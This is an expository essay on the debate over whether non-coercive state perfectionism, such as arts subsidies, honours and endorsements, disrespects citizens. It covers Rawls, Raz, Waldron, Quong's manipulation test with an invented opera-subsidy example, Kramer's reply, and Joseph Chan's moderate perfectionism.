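# The neutralist objection to non-coercive perfectionism: whether subsidies and endorsements disrespect citizens

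## State support for good lives without force, and the case for neutrality

Governments often spend public money to help people live well, as when a city pays part of an opera house's running costs. Suppose the councillors vote for the grant because they think opera enriches the lives of those who come to know it. Nobody has to attend, and people who prefer football can keep watching it. The only change they are likely to notice is that opera tickets are cheaper. Since the 1970s, political philosophers have argued over whether such a policy can wrong anyone, and if so, whom.

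The most obvious person to object to an opera grant is the taxpayer who never goes. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, called this person "the indignant taxpayer", and The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) gives the principle behind the indignation, that people should pay for a facility in proportion to the benefit they get from it. This complaint is about money, and it applies equally to a bridge the taxpayer never crosses. Suppose the taxpayer is a football fan and the city refunds his share of the grant. His government still acts on the view that opera is a better thing to care about than football, and some liberal philosophers hold that this alone fails to respect him.

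Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, names Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany, France and the United States among the countries that already spend significant sums on the arts. According to The Other Journal, arguments from the worth of the arts are prominent in the charter of the National Endowment for the Arts, the American federal body that makes arts grants.

### Perfectionism and neutrality

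In this debate, perfectionism is the view that the state may promote ways of life because they are valuable, or discourage them because they are not. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022) defines it similarly and adds that present-day perfectionists generally do not want the state to pursue a religious doctrine. In ethics, the word has an older use, for theories on which some things are good whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. A political perfectionist needs some such theory, but it need not be narrow. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), points out that a perfectionist can believe that many incompatible ways of living are good, with no ranking among them. She cannot believe, however, that every way of living is as good as every other.

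A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. It may be a worked-out religion or a loose set of attachments to family, fishing and the local team. Neutrality is the principle that the state's reasons for acting should not include the judgment that one conception is better than another.

Neutrality of justification restricts the reasons a government may use to justify a policy, not the policy's effects. Almost everything a government does makes some lives easier to lead and others harder. A limit on exhaust fumes suits walkers better than it suits people who love old cars, and a faith that can survive only by controlling the state will decline under freedom of religion. Neutrality of effect would rule out both measures, but neutrality of justification allows them as long as the case for them does not depend on walking being nobler than driving or on the faith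 being false.

If the council pays for the opera house because visitors fill the hotels and the town earns its money back, the grant can be neutral in justification, even though opera lovers gain the most. The same grant breaches the principle if the council pays because it thinks opera is finer than football. A council also breaches the principle if it closes the house because it thinks opera decadent, even though it spends nothing. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Hume quotes, similarly argued that no government should defend its spending by assuming that looking at a Titian is worthier than watching football on television.

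Officials could evade the neutrality principle by citing a respectable reason for a policy and concealing their real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism describes how neutralists have tightened their principle in response. Because officials' motives are mixed and often hidden, some writers apply the principle to the justifications that officials give in public. But a state could then promote one church by arguing that a common faith serves the neutral end of keeping the peace. Some neutralists now add that the state may not deliberately favour some conceptions of the good, even in pursuit of neutral ends. Hume suggests testing sincerity by asking whether the policy serves its declared end efficiently, compared with the known alternatives. A council that cites tourism as its reason would need to explain its choice if a football museum could draw twice as many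 visitors.

Jonathan Quong, who argues against perfectionism in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), distinguishes the positions by two questions, which Ben Colburn sets out in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (2012). The first is whether liberal political philosophy must rest on some ideal of a worthwhile life. The second is whether a liberal state may promote or discourage activities because of their intrinsic value. Joseph Raz, who in 1986 defended subsidies for valuable pursuits as part of a politics of personal autonomy, answers yes to both. Dworkin, as Quong reads him, answers yes to the first and no to the second. Political liberals, including John Rawls, Charles Larmore and Quong himself, answer no to both because they hold that political power must rest on reasons that people with different conceptions of the good can accept. Joseph Chan answers no to the first and yes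 to the second, since his moderate perfectionism supports particular goods without resting on a complete doctrine of life.

### Measures short of force

Perfectionists have their own reasons to avoid force. Coercion is poorly suited to promoting goods that people must take up for themselves. A law that forced someone to attend the opera could not make him appreciate it. Non-coercive perfectionism therefore relies on gentler measures, which vary considerably in strength.

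Among the ways a state can promote good lives without force, taxes on disfavoured pursuits are the strongest. A heavy duty on gambling leaves it legal but deliberately makes it noticeably more expensive. Subsidies make favoured pursuits cheaper, or even pay people to take them up, as when a government gives a tax break to citizens who visit art museums. Free provision, such as a public library, comes next because it offers an option without paying anyone to use it, though this ranking is debatable, since a price of zero is the largest possible discount. Honours, such as medals and titles, leave the public's prices unchanged and confer esteem on a few people who have done something well. Official endorsement, which may be only a poster or a minister's speech in praise of reading, is the weakest in material terms.

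Each measure on this list costs less public money than the one before. The indignant taxpayer therefore has a real grievance about a large subsidy, very little of one about a medal and almost none about a speech. If the speech still wrongs the football fan, the wrong must lie in his government's opinion of his life or in the kind of reason it acts on. Whether taxation makes the more expensive measures coercive is a separate dispute. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, allows for calling them "indirectly coercive".

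### Rawls on excellence and the public purse

The modern argument starts from Rawls (1921–2002), an American philosopher. His *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, talents, religion and aims. Rawls argues that they would reject a principle of perfection, which tells society to maximise human excellence in art, science and culture. They know that they will have religious, moral or cultural commitments of some kind, but they share no measure for ranking them. Anyone who accepts a public standard of excellence therefore risks his own freedom, since the standard may count against his commitments.

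Rawls grants that one person's work is often plainly superior to another's and that people's activities differ vastly in worth, so this case for neutrality does not rest on doubt about values. He denies only that such differences give anyone a claim on the state. Music lovers may form associations to pursue music at their own expense, as believers form churches.

Rawls found it harder to reject a milder perfectionism, which weighs excellence as one consideration among several. He admitted that such views "are not easy to argue against". He replied that criteria of excellence are too unsettled for public use, and that people appeal to them when they run out of better arguments, as when they want to forbid sexual relationships that they find shameful. This reply is strong against prohibitions, like the one in his example, but weaker against an arts council whose mistakes amount to funding a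 few dull productions.

Rawls allows a just society to fund opera publicly through what he calls the exchange branch, a special representative body for public spending beyond what justice requires. The body follows a rule from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Whoever proposes an expenditure must also propose how to divide its cost, and the proposal passes only if the members agree unanimously, or nearly so.

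An invented example shows how the rule works. A town of 1,000 people is considering an opera house that costs $30,000 a year. Two hundred residents would each give up to $200 a year to have it, and the rest would give nothing, so it is worth $40,000 a year to the town. An equal tax of $30 a head would still fail, because eight hundred people would be paying for something they do not want. A tax of $150 on each enthusiast would pass, since each would pay $50 less than the opera house is worth to them and nobody else would pay anything. In general, the bill can be divided so that nobody pays more than the opera house is worth to them exactly when those individual values add up to at least the cost. With only one hundred enthusiasts, the total would be $20,000, and no division could win everyone's consent. Rawls, following Wicksell, calls such an expenditure wasteful.

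Within Rawls's exchange branch, citizens may vote to fund opera simply because they think it excellent. The state only assures each contributor that the others will pay too, and it taxes nobody without consent. Outside the exchange branch, Rawls rules out subsidising opera, theatres or universities for their intrinsic value when this imposes significant expense on people who get no compensating benefit. He still permits funding that helps to secure equal liberty or serves the long-term interests of the worst off.

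The exchange branch is hard to picture as a working institution. Rawls himself notes that people conceal their preferences to lower their share of the cost, that they bargain from unequal strength, and that the scheme makes sense only if incomes are already just. Hume adds that where a good reaches everyone, those who declined to pay still enjoy it. The principle is clear enough, though. Admirers of a pursuit may use the machinery of the state to fund it together, but they may not make everyone else pay. A city breaks this rule if it funds its opera house by majority vote, out of general taxation and because opera is excellent. But the objection is largely about expense, so it gives a football fan little ground for opposing a state medal for a soprano.

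### Reasonable pluralism and legitimacy

By *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had come to think that his earlier theory relied on a comprehensive doctrine, a broad outlook on value and conduct of a kind that a free people will never all share. The later book starts from reasonable pluralism, the fact that under free institutions people who reason well and in good faith reach incompatible religious, moral and philosophical doctrines. Rawls attributes this to what he calls the burdens of judgment. The evidence on deep questions conflicts, people weigh the same considerations differently, and each person's life experience shapes their judgment. Such disagreement is not a sign of stupidity or selfishness, and only oppression could end it. It also does not show that there is no truth about the good life.

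On Rawls's account, people who disagree this deeply are still free and equal citizens because they have two moral powers. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets a person understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Equality requires only a minimum of each, so a connoisseur's better taste gives him no extra standing. Because the second power includes revision, a citizen's standing doesn't depend on the conception she currently holds, so a convert, for example, keeps her property and her vote.

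Rawls builds his liberal principle of legitimacy from these ideas. The principle, quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, holds that citizens use political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials every free and equal citizen can reasonably be expected to endorse, on the basis of ideas acceptable to common human reason. Gerald Gaus reconstructs the argument in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*. Suppose that Alpha and Beta hold reasonable doctrines that contradict each other. Alpha cannot reasonably be expected to endorse Beta's doctrine, and therefore cannot reasonably be expected to endorse a constitution that depends on it. Under reasonable pluralism, every doctrine contradicts one that some other reasonable citizen holds. So the constitution must rest on ideas that all reasonable doctrines can accept, such as the idea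 of society as a fair system of cooperation. Gaus thinks this proves more than Rawls intended, because the argument does not depend on how comprehensive a doctrine is. It also rules out basing the constitution on any single belief that reasonable people dispute, including many beliefs about politics.

Rawls's principle of legitimacy applies to constitutional essentials, which do not include an arts budget, and Rawls accepted that this leaves room for grants like the one to the opera house. In later writing he held that once the essentials and basic justice are secure, a democratic electorate may vote large sums for grand projects in art and science, and may protect a wilderness for its beauty. This is much less strict than the near-unanimity he required in 1971. Quong is stricter and demands neutral reasons even for everyday decisions such as where to build a park. The objection to the city's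 grant is therefore more Quong's than Rawls's, and a person can accept Rawls's principle of legitimacy without accepting the objection.

Quong also explains, in his interview with Richard Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, that laws need justification only to reasonable citizens, meaning people who already see one another as free and equal and think that society ought to run on fair terms of cooperation. A zealot who rejects those ideas has no veto, but someone who accepts them and finds opera worthless can veto at least the claim that opera makes for a better life.

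These arguments rest on an idea of respect. Larmore holds that the capacity to think and act on reasons distinguishes persons, and that respecting them in politics means insisting on principles as justifiable to others as to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism describes two readings of this idea. On the first, the state must respect people's capacity to examine and revise their views, as a council seems to do when it supports opera and gives honest reasons for doing so. On the second, the state must also respect the views themselves, provided that people hold them reasonably and have built their identity on them. Only the second reading gives neutrality much support, and it faces a trade-off over what counts as reasonable. A low standard protects nearly every outlook, including silly ones, so respect is no longer tied to the capacity for reasons that called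 for it, while a high standard leaves many outlooks unprotected.

Rawls describes political power as always coercive, but a government that only pays, provides or praises seems to use little of that power. Critics of such a government make four charges that they think apply even without force. The charge of manipulation is that the state steers people by changing what their options cost, when it should let them judge each pursuit on its merits. The charge of paternalism, in Quong's sense, is that the state tries to benefit citizens partly because it doubts that they would choose well by themselves. The charge of insult is that a government that ranks ways of life demeans the citizens whose lives it ranks low. The charge of failed public justification is that the policy rests on a judgment about the good that some reasonable citizens cannot accept.

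## Raz's subsidies and the charge that they manipulate, from 1986

The charge of manipulation grew out of a dispute about Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz pointed out that much perfectionist policy is far milder than its popular image, which he thought was of a government that jails people for their religion, opinions or long hair. A state may honour artists, give grants or loans to people who start community centres, or tax one leisure activity, such as hunting, more heavily than others. Moked builds on this passage in *Perfectionism, Economic (Dis)Incentives, and Political Coercion* (2009). Neutralists often argue against perfectionism on the grounds that coercion is evil. Moked argues that this cannot rule out perfectionism as a whole, because perfectionist policy commonly uses subsidies and selective taxes.

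### Autonomy and its conditions

Raz defended these policies as ways of helping people to live autonomously. For Raz, an autonomous person is part author of her own life and shapes it through a succession of free choices. Quong, in his interview with Marshall, lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy. A person needs the mental abilities to understand and navigate her choices, an adequate range of options that differ enough from one another, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. A villager who can only farm or starve lacks adequate options, however clear-headed he is. A woman who could become a doctor or a singer, but studies medicine because her father threatens to disown her, has adequate options but isn't independent.

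Raz adds that autonomy has value only when a person uses it to pursue something good. The state therefore has no reason to preserve worthless options for the sake of variety, but it has good reason to support valuable ones. He also holds that citizens owe one another the conditions of autonomy, and that withholding them is a harm. His version of the harm principle allows the state to use coercion only to prevent harm. A council may therefore compel people to pay for an adequate range of options, for example by taxing them to keep an opera house open, but it may not compel anyone to take up any of those options.

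### Waldron on distorted choices

In a 1989 reply to Raz, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that a selective tax is closer to force than Raz allowed. A government that taxes hunting attaches an unwelcome consequence to it, much as a robber who demands your money or your life does to keeping your money. Moked answers that an incentive coerces only if it is so strong that the alternative is no longer a real option, and a one-dollar tax on a ten-dollar activity is not that strong. This seems right, but it defends only modest taxes, since a $5,000 licence fee would end hunting for most people almost as surely as a ban.

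Waldron's more distinctive objection applies to small incentives too. He held that people should choose a pursuit for its merits, and that a government which changes the price gets them to choose for some other reason. He wrote that a tax works by "distorting the individual's understanding of the merits of the choice", and a subsidy gives people a false picture of what an activity costs. Tomaštík and Baroš (2023), in *Perfekcionistická kritika liberalizmu verejného rozumu*, a Slovak article on the perfectionist critique of public reason, also report his view that a state which deliberately rearranges people's options treats them as incapable of independent moral decisions.

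If this claim is about what people believe, it is weak, because someone who pays 20 for a seat that costs 50 to provide may know both figures, and the opera house can print them on the ticket. Moked accepts that some manipulation exploits a weakness without deceiving anyone. A theatre that lured a recovering alcoholic with free drinks would manipulate him even if it told him nothing false. But a moderate discount, open to everyone, need not exploit any weakness.

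Waldron could give up the claim about belief and still object that the discount gets people to the opera for the wrong reason, because they go for the low price. Moked replies with the example of a composer who can write concert music or advertising jingles. The state offers grants for serious music, while advertisers pay very well for jingles. The grant and the advertisers' fee are both external to the merits of the music, so if the grant corrupts her choice, the fee does too. The objection therefore gives no reason to restrict the state in particular.

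Raz had gone further in his 1989 reply and doubted that most options have merits one can identify apart from social conditions. Moked thinks this is too strong, since a composer can surely distinguish the beauty of a quartet from the money she would earn by writing it. But she cannot find the quartet's "natural" price, the price it would have without any institution's influence. Waldron needs such a price, because without it the subsidised price has nothing to distort.

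A subsidy can even improve people's reasons. When seats are cheap, a music lover on a low wage can decide whether to go based on the programme instead of mainly the price. Other people may go on a whim because a ticket costs little, and find that they like it. Moked is less confident about people who resist the activity being subsidized. He says that if the worry about motives proves serious, governments should set incentives too low to sway them. Perfectionists could still reach people who had never considered opera, but would have to give up on those set against it.

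### Quong's test

Quong's version of the charge in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) does not require anyone to be mistaken about opera or to go for a bad reason. He aims to show that Raz cannot consistently oppose coercion and support subsidies. Quong's *Replies to Lister, Kulenović, Zoffoli, Zelić, and Baccarini* (2014) restates the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can pursue the good autonomously without independence.
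2. Coercion and manipulation both undermine independence.
3. Selective taxes, subsidies and similar incentives manipulate people.
4. So if Raz's concern for autonomy rules out coercive perfectionism, it also rules out these non-coercive forms.

Raz accepts the first two steps. He wrote that both coercion and manipulation "subject the will of one person to that of another". The argument therefore depends on the claim that subsidies manipulate, and Quong supports that claim with a test from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion". According to Nozick, a person who acts because of a threat is subject to someone else's will, while a person who acts because of an offer is not. One way to tell them apart is that people are usually glad to receive an offer but would rather never have received a threat.

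Quong treats an opera subsidy as a tax plus a price cut, rather than simply an offer of cheaper tickets, because taxpayers fund the discount. On the reconstruction in Billingham (2017), *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, one agent manipulates another if he deliberately changes her options to get her to make a choice she would not otherwise have made, and she preferred the options she had before. Quong thinks taxpayers would prefer their earlier options because, if they kept their money, they could spend it on opera or on anything else.

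In an invented town, three taxpayers, Ana, Ben and Cy, each have 200 to spend this season. An opera ticket costs 50. The council takes 40 from each taxpayer and uses the 120 to cut the price to 20. Ana, who never went before, now goes once. Ben goes three times, as he always did. Cy still never goes. The opera house sells four tickets, and the discount of 30 on each uses up the 120.

| Tickets bought | Money left without the scheme | Money left with the scheme |
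|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 |
| 1 | 150 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 |

Ana did not buy a ticket at 50, so an evening at the opera is worth at most 50 to her. At the new price of 20 she gains at most 30 from going, but she has paid 40 in tax, so she is worse off by at least 10. The table also shows that she now has one evening at the opera and 140 left, whereas before the scheme she turned down the same evening with 150 left. If the council set the discount to draw people like her to the opera, her case meets both parts of the test.

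Ben used to pay 150 for his three tickets. He now pays 60 for them and 40 in tax. He is 50 better off and goes as often as before, so his case meets neither part. Cy has lost 40 and gained nothing. He has the indignant taxpayer's complaint about money, but his choice hasn't changed, so the council has taxed him without manipulating him. If an attempt is enough, as Quong's 2014 wording suggests, Cy's case also counts, provided the council was trying to win him over too.

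In the 2014 replies Quong claimed more than Ana's case supports. He wrote that citizens "must rationally disprefer" a tax-and-subsidy scheme because it reduces the range of ways they can spend their own resources. Ben's case shows that this is not generally true. Under the scheme he can no longer skip the opera and keep 200, but he can now go three times and keep 100. Quong's claim would hold if every citizen got back in discounts exactly what he paid in tax, because each could then have bought the same things without the scheme, but real subsidies move money from some citizens to others.

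The example also shows how to tell who gains. If everyone pays the same tax and the discounts use up the revenue, the tax divided by the discount equals the average number of tickets per taxpayer, which here is 40 divided by 30, or one and a third. Anyone who already went more often than that gains. The people certain to lose are those who go less often than the average under the scheme, and of these, the council can have manipulated only those whose choices it changed.

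### What the test covers

The council's reason for wanting to fill the opera house doesn't affect this arithmetic. Suppose it cares only about hotel bookings and thinks a full house will bring in tourists. Ana still pays the same tax, faces the same price and makes the same choice. So by Quong's test, the council can manipulate her even when its reason is neutral.

Some perfectionist measures pass the test easily. A medal for a soprano, for example, leaves everyone's options much as they were. Moked mentions that governments could fund perfectionist programmes from lottery proceeds, which people pay voluntarily, and a discount funded this way would give Ana a cheaper ticket without first taking 40 from her. A tax on hunting is much more vulnerable to the charge, since a hunter who gives up the sport because of the tax has clearly lost by it. As a general argument against non-coercive perfectionism,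 the charge therefore works well against selective taxes, applies to subsidies only in the case of some taxpayers, and hardly applies to honours. But Quong needs it mainly against Raz, who had himself listed manipulation alongside coercion as a threat to independence.

Quong's argument may fail even against Raz, because the two probably do not mean the same thing by manipulation. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but perverts the way she reaches decisions. A discount changes Ana's options and leaves her to decide as she always does, by comparing what the evening is worth to her with what it costs. If the second step of Quong's argument uses Raz's sense of the word and the third uses a sense adapted from Nozick, the conclusion does not follow.

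Quong could reply that the label is unimportant, and that Raz should care about whether one person's will is subject to another's. That is fair, but the comparison with threats is still weak. A robber controls people by threatening to hurt them only if they refuse, but the council takes 40 from Ana whether or not she goes to the opera. When she decides how to spend the evening, she has already paid the tax, and only the discount gives her a reason to go. She has a grievance about the tax, perhaps a good one, but it is hard to see how a payment she cannot avoid by obeying puts her will under the council's control.

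### What citizens already owe one another

Raz's defenders have mostly accepted Quong's account of manipulation and attacked his starting point. The definition in the 2014 replies compares a person's new situation with "a morally acceptable status quo". A condition like this is necessary. If Ana owes Ben 40 and he collects it, she would probably have preferred to keep the money, but she cannot complain that she lost something rightfully hers.

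Billingham credits the reply to Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, who presented it at a 2013 conference on Quong's book. Quong compares the subsidy with citizens keeping the money. On Raz's view, however, citizens have a duty to secure an adequate range of valuable options for one another, and the tax collects what they owe. A town where everyone keeps the 40 and the options are missing is therefore not a morally acceptable starting point for the comparison. According to Tomaštík and Baroš, Kramer later concluded that the money rightfully belongs to the government responsible for carrying out those duties.

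With this correction, Ana's case no longer meets the test. If she owes the 40, only 160 is hers, with or without the discount. We should therefore compare having 160 with tickets at 50 to having 160 with tickets at 20, and she prefers the cheaper tickets.

In 2014 Quong answered a related argument by Enes Kulenović, whose paper on the book appeared in the same journal issue. Kulenović said that an opera subsidy is meant to preserve a valuable option that would otherwise disappear or become a luxury for the rich. On his account, autonomy requires the option of going to the opera, though nobody has to use it. Quong replied that a policy can be manipulative even if its motive is good, because the state still deliberately shifts each citizen from having more money and opera at the market price to having less money and opera at a lower price.

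That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that kind intentions settle the matter, but it does not answer Kramer. Quong again takes the acceptable status quo to be one where citizens keep the money, which is the point in dispute. Billingham makes the same complaint about the 2011 book. Quong's reason is that he assumes everyone already holds a fair share of resources. If so, Ana's 40 is part of her fair share and the council has no prior claim to it. But Raz can accept that wealth should be fairly distributed and still hold that citizens also owe one another a supply of worthwhile things to do.

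The disagreement is therefore about justice, and one must settle it before saying whether the council has manipulated Ana. Tomaštík and Baroš note that Quong could have directly attacked the duties Raz posits but did not. Without doing so, he has not shown that Raz contradicts himself, because those duties are part of the theory whose consistency is in question. Kramer's *One Cheer for Autonomy-centered Perfectionism* defends Raz against this charge, though its subtitle calls it an "arm's-length defense".

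Tomaštík and Baroš also object that Quong's starting point would condemn much ordinary public spending. A resident of the capital pays towards village schools that she would never have supported voluntarily, and few people think this illegitimate. The example doesn't work against Quong as it stands, because the state is not trying to change what she does. Cheap bus fares meant to draw drivers off the roads would be a better example. Some driver will surely be in Ana's position, switching to the bus although he would rather have kept his tax money and gone on driving. Quong can reply that drivers owe other people cleaner air, so the situation without the tax was unjust. That is reasonable, but Kramer makes the same kind of argument for opera.

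The reply does not protect every subsidy that perfectionists favour. Raz's duty is to provide an adequate range of options, which need not include opera. A town with a library, a choir, a theatre and a football club may have enough already. If it does, a tax for an opera house takes money that Ana does not owe, and Quong's comparison applies again. The reply is strongest where a subsidy fills a serious gap. Billingham points out that it also requires that the options would run short without the state.

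### The dilemma for Raz

If the reply about duties fails, Raz could accept that a subsidy manipulates people and argue that it is worth it. In one version of this argument, which Quong calls the "diachronic defence", a small loss of independence now may be acceptable for the sake of a more autonomous life later. Quong concedes that this defence works for subsidies, but a state could use the same reasoning to defend coercion. It might ban gambling on the ground that people who keep their savings will have more to choose from in ten years. Raz would then have to give up the harm principle and with it, in Quong's view, his claim to be a liberal. Billingham sums up the dilemma as a choice between liberalism and perfectionism.

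Quong also thinks that Raz's case for the harm principle is fragile in itself. According to Colburn's account of Quong's reading, Raz argues that we should not reduce people's ability to choose the good in order to stop them from choosing badly, and that in practice coercion always reduces it. For example, a man imprisoned for gambling also loses the chance to go fishing. But this argument depends on coercion using blunt instruments such as prisons. In the interview with Marshall, Quong imagines a government that hypnotises its citizens so that bad options, such as watching Michael Bay's films, never occur to them. The citizens lose no good options, so Raz's argument does not seem to rule out the practice, although it would be profoundly illiberal.

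Raz's natural answer is that hypnosis violates independence because it manipulates people. Quong would reply that subsidies manipulate them too, but he uses the word in a different sense. Raz meant perverting the way people reach decisions, which hypnosis does and an openly advertised discount does not. As long as he keeps to that definition, he can condemn hypnosis and still support opera grants. He must still explain why a loss of independence is bad when the options it removes are worthless, since he thinks autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good options.

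Colburn offers an explanation that does not depend on which options coercion removes. He argues that a person is autonomous only if she is responsible for how her life goes, meaning both that her own free choices made it go that way and that it is appropriate to hold her to account for the result. Coercion always weakens her responsibility in at least one of these senses. For example, someone who gives up gambling only because the police will arrest him deserves less credit than someone who thought better of it. Coercing people for their own good therefore always reduces their autonomy, however precisely the state targets it, which gives Raz a principled reason to oppose it.

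Whether this also saves subsidies depends on whether they weaken responsibility, and Colburn suspects that the perfectionist will probably have to concede the point to Quong. Ana's case suggests otherwise. The discount helps to explain why she went, but she still seems responsible for going, because she knew the price and could have stayed at home and kept the 160. Similarly, people who buy their coats in a sale are no less responsible for what they wear. Colburn's doubt is more serious for incentives so large that few people could refuse them, and for those that work only because nobody notices them.

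## Joseph Chan's moderate perfectionism, 2000

Quong's charge of manipulation depends on Raz giving autonomy a special place. A perfectionist who values independence as one good among many can admit that a subsidy slightly reduces people's independence and still think it worthwhile. Joseph Chan, a political theorist then at the University of Hong Kong, is a perfectionist of this sort. In *Legitimacy, unanimity, and perfectionism*, Chan (2000) argued that the state may promote many goods without deriving them from autonomy or any other master value.

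*A compatibilidade entre o perfeccionismo moderado de Joseph Chan* (de Araújo, Mauricio Junior and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chan starts by asking why the state should not help people to live well, given that they care about doing so. Governments already promote prosperity, health and education. Chan adds that most Western political thinkers have taken the perfectionist view for granted, and he concludes that the neutralist must make the case against it. The appeal to tradition is weak, since for much of that history Western states also enforced a religion. The comparison with health is harder to dismiss. A neutralist must explain why a city may build a swimming pool because exercise prevents heart disease, but not because swimming is a good way to spend an afternoon.

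Chan notes that neutralists object only to "state perfectionism". They do not mind if churches, clubs and charities promote their own ideals, which he calls "social perfectionism".

### Goods and ways of life

Chan thinks much of the neutralist case depends on leaving the phrase "conception of the good life" vague. If it means something like a strict religion, which covers the whole of life and demands full allegiance, he agrees that the state should not adopt one. But people also make much smaller judgments about what is good. Chan sorts the contents of a conception of the good into agency goods, prudential goods and ways of life.

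Agency goods are virtues or dispositions that are part of living well, such as practical wisdom, courage, temperance and sincerity. Prudential goods are things that contribute to a person's good life, such as aesthetic experience, human relationships and knowledge. A way of life is "a person's pattern of living", a particular way of ranking and pursuing these goods. A monk and a trial lawyer may both value knowledge, courage and friendship but organise their days around them very differently.

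Chan holds that reasonable people hardly disagree about whether any one of these goods is good, though they do disagree about how much each one matters. He doubts that anyone could justify a complete ranking of goods and ways of life, but he allows limited comparisons. He thinks no reasonable person would deny that someone who is intelligent, upright and gifted in music and philosophy, with a good family and good friends, has a better life than someone addicted to drugs who spends all his time feeding the addiction, at the expense of every other good. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, adds an example from the political theorist Simon Caney, that a life of long hours spent repeating monotonous tasks is impoverished.

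These comparisons are easy because they barely depend on how one ranks the goods. Suppose we scored the musician and the addict on knowledge, friendship, practical wisdom and aesthetic experience. The musician would score higher on all four, so her total would be higher whatever positive weight we gave to each. The addict may have more moments of intense pleasure, but someone would have to value pleasure above nearly everything else to reverse the result. But if we compared an opera lover with a football fan, the opera lover might score higher on aesthetic experience and the football fan on companionship. The result would then depend on the weights, about which Chan admits that people reasonably disagree.

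On Chan's view, a council can therefore say that aesthetic experience is good for people and that opera provides it, but not that opera lovers live better than football fans. This gives the council a reason to support opera, but doesn't settle how much to spend on it when the same money could pay for a football pitch. Chan could answer that councillors weigh such claims case by case without endorsing a general ranking. That seems fair, since people dividing a household budget rarely have a theory of value. However, football fans may still notice if the case-by-case decisions always favour opera.

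Chan calls perfectionism extreme when the state relies on a comprehensive doctrine that ranks goods and ways of life. Moderate perfectionism uses only judgments about particular goods and limited comparisons between particular lives. Araujo, Mauricio Junior and colleagues (2022), in *Uma crítica às formulações do perfeccionismo político*, object that Chan's position is still comprehensive and that he wrongly calls it political. The dispute is partly about what "comprehensive" means. Rawls also recognised partially comprehensive doctrines, which cover some values outside politics and may be loosely organised. Chan avoids full doctrines of life, but Rawls would exclude partial ones too from the justification of constitutional essentials. Chan's judgments can therefore be acceptable only because citizens share them, since their limited scope is not enough.

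### Means, competing aims and civil society

Moderate perfectionism also avoids force. It favors subsidies and taxes over imprisonment, which leaves people to decide for themselves how to live. Mang counts compulsory schooling as coercive and voluntary classes as non-coercive. Like Wall, he is willing to call such tax-funded measures indirectly coercive. His reason for avoiding direct force is largely practical, since he thinks it usually works badly. That reason would not apply to a ban that worked well, whereas an appeal to people's right to run their own lives still would.

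Chan's perfectionism is "mixed" because it weighs good lives against other values. A council may think opera excellent and still spend the money on a hospital. A "pure" perfectionist would consider only good lives. Chan's view is also "multicentred" because it treats the state as a supplement to civil society and does not assume that officials should take the lead. A council that matches the money a choral society has raised fits this description better than one that founds a municipal choir. Wall credits Chan with the distinction between multicentred and state-centred views in his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism.

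These features put Chan close to the milder perfectionism that Rawls admitted was hard to argue against. In a footnote, Chan wrote that Rawls's arguments are "only effective in excluding an extreme version of perfectionism". De Araújo and colleagues go further, holding that Chan's view is fully compatible with Rawls's theory of justice. They rely on what Rawls called the Aristotelian principle, that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities grow or become more complex. Wall infers that developing one's abilities is good for people in general, and that the state may help when this is too expensive for individuals and private support falls short.

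This reading of *A Theory of Justice* is too generous to Chan. Rawls could accept that playing a quartet is more satisfying than playing scales and still deny that other people should have to pay for the lessons. Chan also doesn't require anything like the near-unanimity that Rawls required in 1971, so his view fits better with Rawls's later, more permissive position on grants for art and science.

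### Nagel's higher-order unanimity

Chan's main opponents were neutralists who appealed to respect for citizens, including Larmore and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Mang summarises their usual argument in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, writing that because people reasonably disagree about the good life, a state that respects every citizen may not justify its policies by any conception of it. Chan first replies that disagreement about whole ways of life does not extend to every judgment about what is good. He points out that neutralists themselves rely on substantive values such as autonomy, equality and respect between persons. This last point is weaker than he needs, because a person can accept that he owes his neighbours respect without thinking that respecting them makes his own life go better, and only the latter is a view about the good life.

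In his other reply, Chan grants for the sake of argument that every judgment about the good life is controversial. But decisions about criminal punishment and the distribution of wealth are controversial too, and the state enforces them against people who think them badly wrong. Neutralists do not conclude that the state treats these dissenters merely as means to other people's ends. If controversy alone made a decision illegitimate, the state could hardly act at all. Chan therefore asks neutralists to explain why enforcing a disputed decision is a problem only when the dispute concerns the good life. Quong later named this challenge the "asymmetry objection".

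Araujo and colleagues report that Chan found few neutralists who had tried to answer it, and that he considered Nagel's answer the best available. Nagel appealed to a "higher-order unanimity". People disagree about how large the army should be or how long burglars should spend in prison, but they agree that the state must have some policy on defence and crime. Someone who loses the argument over prison sentences has still accepted the need for a common decision, so the state does not merely use her when it enforces the result. Nagel thought that people agree at this higher level out of practical necessity, and that no such necessity requires the state to promote good lives.

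Chan replies that a very strict version of this test, which required everyone to accept the need for state action, would rule out two ordinary tasks of a liberal state. A pacifist may reject any army, and a libertarian may reject any public school. If the neutralist instead asks only whether people have good enough reason to want a common policy, national defence and education pass, but Chan thinks that helping people to live well passes too, at least in its moderate form. He concludes that Nagel's arguments "not only fail to reject perfectionism, but actually vindicate it".

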